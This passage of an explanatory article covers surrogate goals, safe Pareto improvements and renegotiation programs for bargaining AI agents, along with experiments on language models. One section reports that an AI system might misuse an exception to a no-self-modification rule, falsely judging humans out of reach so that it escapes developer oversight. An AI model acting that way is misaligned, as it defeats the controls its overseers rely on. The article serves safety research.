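If the target knew the threatener's costs, it could deflect every threat with a tiny concession. Because it doesn't know them, it has to give up a noticeable amount to deflect most threats. This concession is clearly worthwhile when the original threat would do great harm, but hardly ever when the harm would be moderate.

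Baumann concludes that for some values no surrogate goal is worth adopting, however convenient or inconvenient it is for threateners. This isn't strictly true in his example with normal distributions. If $\mu$ is low enough, the threateners who switch to the surrogate goal find it only slightly more convenient, so the target gains slightly more than it loses. But such a goal would deflect almost no threats, and even the smallest drawback of adopting it would cancel the benefit. The model also leaves out threats that nobody would have made without the surrogate goal, so it may understate the loss.

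### Unilateral SPIs in games between delegates

Oesterheld and Conitzer formally define a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) that only one side has to commit to. In their delegation model, an SPI is unilateral if all players but one leave their delegates' options and payoffs unchanged.

In their example, two players each deploy a robot. Each robot works on Project 1 or Project 2, and the robots are more effective when they work on the same project, but player 1 values Project 1 more and player 2 values Project 2 more. The robots also share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 always does better by stealing from the resource, so robot 2 controls access tightly, which slows down both robots.

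Player 1 can forbid her robot to steal, and robot 2 then has no reason to control access. But this also changes how much player 1 gains from each project, and player 2 might worry that the robots would now be more likely to choose Project 1. Player 1 therefore tells her robot to value the projects as if the theft and tight control continued. Her robot assigns a value of 4 if both robots work on Project 1, 2 if both work on Project 2, and 1 if they work on different projects. Player 2's payoffs are all 1 higher than under tight control, which doesn't affect his robot's choices. If the robots play equivalent games in equivalent ways, they choose the same projects as before and no longer waste effort on guarding the resource.

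Player 2 doesn't have to commit to anything. He can give his robot the usual instructions, or he can act himself after seeing what player 1 has told her robot.

If only player 1 can commit, she could skip the SPI and order her robot to work on Project 1 without stealing. Player 2's best response would be to join it there. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that she may still prefer the SPI, because player 2 may not give his best response. People often reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, even though this loses them money. Player 2 may have committed to retaliating against any commitment that leaves him worse off, or he may want a reputation for resisting coercion. He gains nothing from a reputation for refusing SPIs. But a player who is confident that the other side will give in can do better with an aggressive demand.

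Baumann has a similar reason for wanting surrogate goals to be neutral towards threateners. A commitment never to give in makes threateners worse off, so they may punish an agent for adopting it, and the punishment would harm the agent's original goals. A neutral surrogate goal doesn't make threateners worse off, so they have no reason to object to it.

Surrogate goals, like the robots, need only one side to commit. The target changes what its agent cares about, and the threatener picks the threat that suits it best. By contrast, the SPI for the Demand Game is bilateral, because each parliament tells its own delegate to treat a harmless clash as a war. DiGiovanni describes it as something like a surrogate goal on both sides.

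### Does the argument for renegotiation carry over?

DiGiovanni expects that, with different assumptions, an argument like the one for renegotiation would show that agents have their own incentive to adopt surrogate goals. He also thinks it is unclear whether renegotiation needs much stronger conditions in practice. Both claims are conjectures, as DiGiovanni and colleagues prove their results only for renegotiation and list unilateral SPIs in program games as an open question.

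Suppose a target keeps responding to original threats as before, and makes the same concessions to surrogate threats as it would to original ones. A threatener who doesn't notice or believe the change behaves as before, so the target's payoff is the same. A threatener who makes the same demand but switches to the surrogate threat gets the same concessions, and the target is better off whenever it resists. The target can do worse only against a threatener who demands more because of the surrogate goal, or who would otherwise have made no threat.

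If the target is certain that it won't meet anyone like that, it can adopt the surrogate goal without expecting to lose. This belief would play the same role as the non-punishment assumptions do for renegotiation. It is plausible if everyone knows what both threats cost and $\alpha$ is very close to 1. It is less plausible if the threatener has private information, or if the two threats differ in other ways. For example, death threats are illegal, so some people who would never threaten to kill might be willing to threaten to make a sphere.

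| | Renegotiation with CSR | Surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to commit | Both sides | Only the target |
| What the other side has to do | Use the same template and selection function | Understand the goal, believe in it and find it the better one to threaten |
| What each side has to check | The other's program, including how it would respond to other programs | Whether the target really has the goal |
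| What a player has to believe | Nobody will treat it worse for renegotiating | Nobody will demand more or make extra threats |
| What it has to know about payoffs | Every outcome's payoffs for both sides | How the costs of the two threats compare for the threatener |
| When to adopt it | Together with the default program | Arguably before any other bargaining commitment |
| Harm it can prevent | Outcomes that are worse for both than another available outcome | Threats carried out against the target |
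| Guaranteed payoff | At least the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), if both add their projections | None |

The comparison partly supports DiGiovanni's doubt. Neither method requires the parties to agree on a fair division, and each depends on a belief that the other side won't exploit it. Renegotiation requires more checking, because a player has to know how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may avoid this if a party delegates entirely to an AI with a verified surrogate goal, but he and his colleagues have not yet established whether they do.

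Surrogate goals have a clear advantage over renegotiation programs while few agents use either. An agent that submits a renegotiation program gains nothing until it meets another agent that has submitted one, but an agent that adopts a surrogate goal gains as soon as it meets a threatener who understands and believes the change, even if that threatener has no interest in cooperating.

But a surrogate goal covers fewer conflicts. In the Scheduling Game, the harm comes from incompatible plans, and neither player carries out a threat that the other could redirect. In a war, if only Aliceland adopted a surrogate goal, it might give Bobbesia something harmless to attack, but Aliceland's attacks on Bobbesia would be just as harmful as before. Both would have to adopt one to remove all the damage.

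Coordination can also become a problem again when there are many possible targets. Baumann gives the example of a woman whose relatives don't want her to die either. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, threatening one of these goals pressures only one person, while threatening to kill her still pressures the whole family, so an extortionist may prefer the death threat. The relatives could avoid this by choosing the same surrogate goal, but each may be tempted to choose a rarer one to attract fewer threats. More generally, people whose original goals overlap would need surrogate goals that overlap to the same extent, and Baumann doesn't know how they could arrange this.

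The timing requirement in the table comes from moral hazard. An agent that already has the surrogate goal still has something to lose from a threat when it decides what to demand, whereas one that plans to adopt the goal later does not. DiGiovanni therefore thinks the order matters more if agents need foreknowledge independence, which requires them to make the same demands they would have made if they hadn't expected the other side to take part. An agent using both methods would then have to adopt its surrogate goal before choosing the default program for renegotiation.

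## What would real agents need in order to use renegotiation?

A renegotiation program requires more of its environment than a surrogate goal does. The proofs assume that commitments bind, that each side can read the other's program and work out how it would have treated a different opponent, that everyone knows all the payoffs, and that neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this an idealised framework and leave relaxing most of the assumptions to later work. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* counts any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources as bargaining, from algorithmic trading and litigation to diplomacy between national AI projects. Few such disputes are likely to meet every assumption.

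### Promises that hold after the clash

In the made-up war over a territory worth 10, both countries prefer a lottery to fighting. But after the draw, the loser has nothing, whereas a war would still be worth 5 to the first country or 1 to the second. Unless something binds the loser to the result, it will fight, and a winner who foresees this gains little from the lottery.

The default also has to be binding. If player 1 in the Scheduling Game could drop "always slot 1" after seeing a clash, player 2 could insist on slot 2 and wait for player 1 to give in.

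Macé and colleagues require common knowledge that every commitment is credible. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might achieve this by deploying subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. He also counts a change to an agent's own values or decision theory as a commitment.

The promises that Sauerberg and Oesterheld study, which others can check only afterwards, are a weaker substitute. Somebody has to punish a breach, and the penalty has to exceed what the loser gains by fighting. In the lottery, the penalty has to be more than 5 for the first country and more than 1 for the second. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by more than 7, neither would want to fight after losing the lottery, though the loser might still threaten to. This step therefore needs the least enforcement in the worst wars.

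### Reading the other side's program

If neither program recognises the other's renegotiation code, the parties miss out on the improvement but are no worse off than they would have been without renegotiation. If only one program recognises the other's code, the result can be worse than the original conflict, because one country stands down its army to settle the dispute by lottery while the other attacks.

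The parties could reduce this risk by using a shared device that reads both programs and gives a single verdict. The agents in DiGiovanni's doomsday example already send their programs to a central server. But they would have to trust the server and know that each program really controls the party that submitted it. This is harder for an AI system whose bargaining policy is stored in neural network weights, since there may be no short text that states the policy.

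### Checking how it would have behaved

Player 1 also needs to know what player 2's program would have done against a different opponent. Suppose they meet in slot 3 after player 2 refused slot 1. Player 2 may refuse slot 1 against every opponent, or it may have refused only because player 1 offered a fallback. The outcome is the same in both cases, so player 1 can't learn which is true by watching the game.

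Player 1 must be able to check player 2's code to enforce the condition that protects the fallback from exploitation. DiGiovanni lists this requirement among the assumptions he wants to relax.

Other evidence could help a little. Player 1 could look at how player 2 has treated opponents without a fallback, but those disputes may have differed in other ways. If player 2 is an AI system, player 1 could test a copy of it in simulated negotiations, as long as the copy can't tell a test from a real negotiation.

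Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games avoid the problem because the players only have to check the token result and the actions that follow it. However, simple token games don't help in the Scheduling Game.

### Payoffs that only one side knows

In the territorial dispute, the countries base the lottery on a 70 per cent chance that the first country would win. Suppose the first country privately knows its chance is $w$. War is then worth $10w - 2$ to it, and the lottery is worth 7, so it prefers the lottery unless $w$ is above 90 per cent. Because war itself loses the country 2, the agreed odds can be somewhat wrong and it will still prefer the lottery. But it also gains by exaggerating its strength, because each percentage point it adds to the agreed odds is worth another 0.1.

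Conditional set-valued renegotiation (CSR) can work even when some information is private. If each side accepts only outcomes that it prefers to its own default, anything in the overlap is better for both, even if neither knows the other's payoffs. Private information is a bigger problem for the Pareto meet projection, because it has to hold the other player's payoff at an exact level.

For example, suppose player 2 secretly values slot 3 at 2 instead of 1. Player 1 offers slot 3 as a fallback, believing it is no better for player 2 than conceding slot 1. But player 2 gets 2 by holding out and 1 by conceding, so the fallback gives it a reason to hold out.

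DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest building on an earlier framework by DiGiovanni and Clifton, in which agents can commit to disclosing private information only under certain conditions. A country's program might reveal the country's true strength only if the other side's program does the same and won't use what it learns to demand more. Each side must be able to verify what the other reveals, since otherwise a weak country could claim to be strong. Macé and colleagues believe extending the theory this way is straightforward, but they don't give a proof.

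### When one side moves first

Suppose player 1 commits first and player 2 sees the commitment before choosing. In the table, player 2 has matching renegotiation code whenever player 1 offers a fallback. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1's commitment | Player 2 gives way | Player 2 insists on slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Always slot 1" | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The same, with slot 3 as a fallback | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
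| The same, with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 as a fallback | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If player 1 makes the plain demand, player 2 gives way. If player 1 adds slot 3 as a fallback, player 2 does equally well by giving way or insisting, and if the fallback is the coin toss, player 2 does better by insisting. Player 1 therefore has a reason to leave out the fallback. The proofs rely on player 1 comparing its programs against the same beliefs about player 2. It can do that when the players choose simultaneously, but here player 2's program depends on which one player 1 picks, so the proofs no longer apply.

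DiGiovanni and colleagues note that a first mover's decision whether to use renegotiation could also signal private information. For instance, if Aliceland offers a fallback, Bobbesia might infer that Aliceland is afraid of war.

Macé and colleagues say they have extended the argument to sequential choices in unpublished work. Under stronger assumptions about beliefs, they claim, each player has its own incentive to use a default that satisfies participation independence, and to renegotiate only with others who do the same. In the table, player 2 would have given way to the plain demand, so its default must also give way to the other two commitments. If player 2 insists instead, player 1 withholds the fallback and player 2 gets 0.

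DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda is more cautious. He writes that the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous choice, but that he and his colleagues still need to check this more precisely. No proof of this extension has been published.

It would also require a new kind of verification. Player 1's program has to determine which default player 2 *would have chosen* if player 1 had offered no fallback, and the program player 2 did choose may not reveal this. In this small example, player 1 can work it out because giving way is clearly the best reply to a plain demand. In a real dispute, player 1 might need to know how player 2 makes decisions. DiGiovanni mentions a speculative possibility that advanced AI systems could make their commitments depend on the beliefs and decision theory behind each other's commitments.

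### When verification lags

In the model, choices are simultaneous if neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own, even if they act at different times. In the earlier example, one AI system might lock in its demand for 60 per cent at noon and the other at one o'clock. If neither can verify the other's commitment until two o'clock, the published theory still applies.

Each system could keep its 60 per cent demand and add a renegotiation clause. Once verification shows that the two commitments have matching clauses, the systems would replace their conflict with an outcome that is no better for either than giving up the whole resource.

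But the systems have to include the clause before they lock in their demands, and they have to verify each other's commitments before the conflict does the damage. Macé and colleagues worry about "flash wars" started by AI systems, and a conflict that fast could be over before either side had read the other's commitment.

### When an agent's choice is evidence about the other's

Two copies of the same AI system may reason so similarly that each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. The published argument leaves out agents who reason this way, so it doesn't show whether they would renegotiate.

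In the earlier example, player 1 expected a conceding program with probability 0.4 and a matching renegotiation program with probability 0.2. Adding renegotiation code raised the value of its demand from 1.2 to 1.4. Now suppose that adding the code makes player 1 think a matching program is 10 percentage points more likely.

| Program that becomes less likely | Value of the demand with renegotiation code |
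|---|---|
| Plain "always slot 2" | $3 \times 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.5$ |
| Conceding program | $3 \times 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2$ |

Renegotiation becomes more attractive in the first case but loses its advantage in the second, where a larger shift would make it worse than the plain demand.

Correlation could also make moral hazard less of a problem. A player who is tempted to hold out because of a fallback may realise that the other player is probably about to do the same. In the earlier example, both would then get 1 instead of the 2 they could have got by settling.

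Newcomb's problem tests whether an agent reasons in this way. A reliable predictor offers a clear box containing a small sum and a closed box, which contains a large sum only if the predictor expected the agent to take just that box. An agent who treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor expected takes only the closed box, while an agent who considers only what its choice causes takes both.

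*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* is an informal test of models current in early 2026. According to its title, the models take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke, apparently in a related puzzle where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. An agent that simply treated its choice as evidence would abstain from smoking, so the models' answers don't fit the simplest form of evidential reasoning. Answers to well-known puzzles are also weak evidence about how a system would choose a binding commitment.

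### Partial counterparts in the real world

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries negotiating over climate change could write bills that bind them to certain policies depending on the terms of other countries' bills. Like programs, these bills would be public texts that refer to one another. But a later parliament could repeal them, and countries usually pass laws one after another. Courts would also have to interpret the conditions, and a bill doesn't show what the legislators would have demanded in other circumstances.

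Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, come closer to the model. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that smart contracts could carry out transactions that depend on other parties' contracts. Anyone who can read the code can check what a contract would do, and the parties don't have to trust anyone to execute it. But a contract controls only the assets placed under it, so it could pay compensation after a lottery over territory but couldn't make an army withdraw.

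In his agenda, DiGiovanni gives two historical precedents for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). One is single combat, where two champions fight in place of their armies. The other is "counting coup", a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. DiGiovanni says there are important disanalogies and plans to discuss them.

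A duel differs from renegotiation in that it need not reflect the balance of power between the armies. In the made-up war, ignoring the cost of the duel, both countries do at least as well with single combat as with war only if the first country's champion has between a 50 and a 90 per cent chance of winning. The loser's army also survives the duel and may fight anyway. Counting coup is further from renegotiation, since it rewarded individual warriors through a shared code of honour and didn't settle what their peoples were fighting over. Both examples show that people can value a less destructive contest, but neither involves checking what the other side would have demanded without it.

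### How early decisions could remove the option

Even if AI systems can one day meet the conditions for SPIs, earlier actions by them or their developers may leave them unable to use SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni leads the work on SPIs, published its 2026 agenda mainly to address this risk. The agenda distinguishes losing the incentive to use SPIs from losing the ability to use them.

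An agent can lose its incentive to use an SPI through bad timing. If SPIs turn out to be harder to motivate when one side moves first, an agent that waits too long to commit may find that its counterpart has already moved. If surrogate goals work only when agents adopt them before any other bargaining commitment, committing to a demand first could stop them from working.

In DiGiovanni's example, a sensible safety rule prevents an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal, which would make later conflicts less harmful. Its developers forbid it to change its values without human approval, and then a war between AI systems kills everyone who could give that approval. The developers could have allowed an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult humans.

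DiGiovanni thinks this exception would add very little risk of misalignment. But the system itself would have to judge whether humans are out of reach and whether a change of values counts as a surrogate goal. It could abuse either judgement to escape the rule, so developers would need to define the exception narrowly.

The agenda proposes collecting scenarios like this one and, if possible, turning them into a short checklist for developers and AI systems. DiGiovanni acknowledges that a checklist may not be much use if most of the risk comes from broad pressures such as commitment races. He also wants to encourage AI companies to take easy precautions, such as including good material about SPIs in training data.

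### Experiments with language models

There has been little experimental work on any of this. When Oesterheld and colleagues published their study of surrogate goals in April 2026, they knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals or SPIs.

They tested whether a language model could learn to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. For each scenario, they sampled 20 responses to measure how often the model gave in.

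The simplest method was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was to fine-tune the model on examples of the desired responses. In the third, the model first decided whether a threat targeted the surrogate goal, then translated it into an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation in a fresh context. The fourth was the same except that a fine-tuned model did the translation.

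The fresh context matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. If detection and translation are perfect, the model in the last step has no information that would lead it to treat the two threats differently. For a single decision, this addresses the earlier worry about delegates who know that a clash won't hurt anyone.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, to check that the models didn't start protecting money in general. The table gives their rough estimates of how much each method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios.

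| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5% with step-by-step reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. It worked less well with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

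The researchers also had to shape the models' ordinary behaviour before testing anything. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made equal treatment trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The study therefore shows that developers can make a model treat two threats alike, but it doesn't show that the model's original responses were sensible.

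The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old by the time the study appeared. They faced written scenarios and could only give in or refuse, so the experiment didn't test whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal. More realistic choices would also make the goal harder to define. A business can answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but there is no obvious equivalent when a rival threatens to burn money.

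In the program games of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models submitted programs that could read each other's code. In two-player games, the models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. Renegotiation requires this ability, but an agent that can write such a program may still have good reasons not to use one, depending on how it expects others to respond.

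The Center on Long-Term Risk is starting to test how models reason about SPIs. It plans to check whether models endorse commitments incompatible with SPIs, including at a user's request, and whether they fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable. It also plans to check whether models misunderstand the concept, are overconfident about unsettled questions, or fail to gather information before a high-stakes commitment. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents in simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy.

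DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well results from current models will carry over to future ones. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a more detailed plan, including his rough sense of which mistakes are unambiguous. By the middle of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first tests and was building a benchmark, but had very limited capacity for the work (*Summer Update 2026*). DiGiovanni's impression from using current models is that they are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material.
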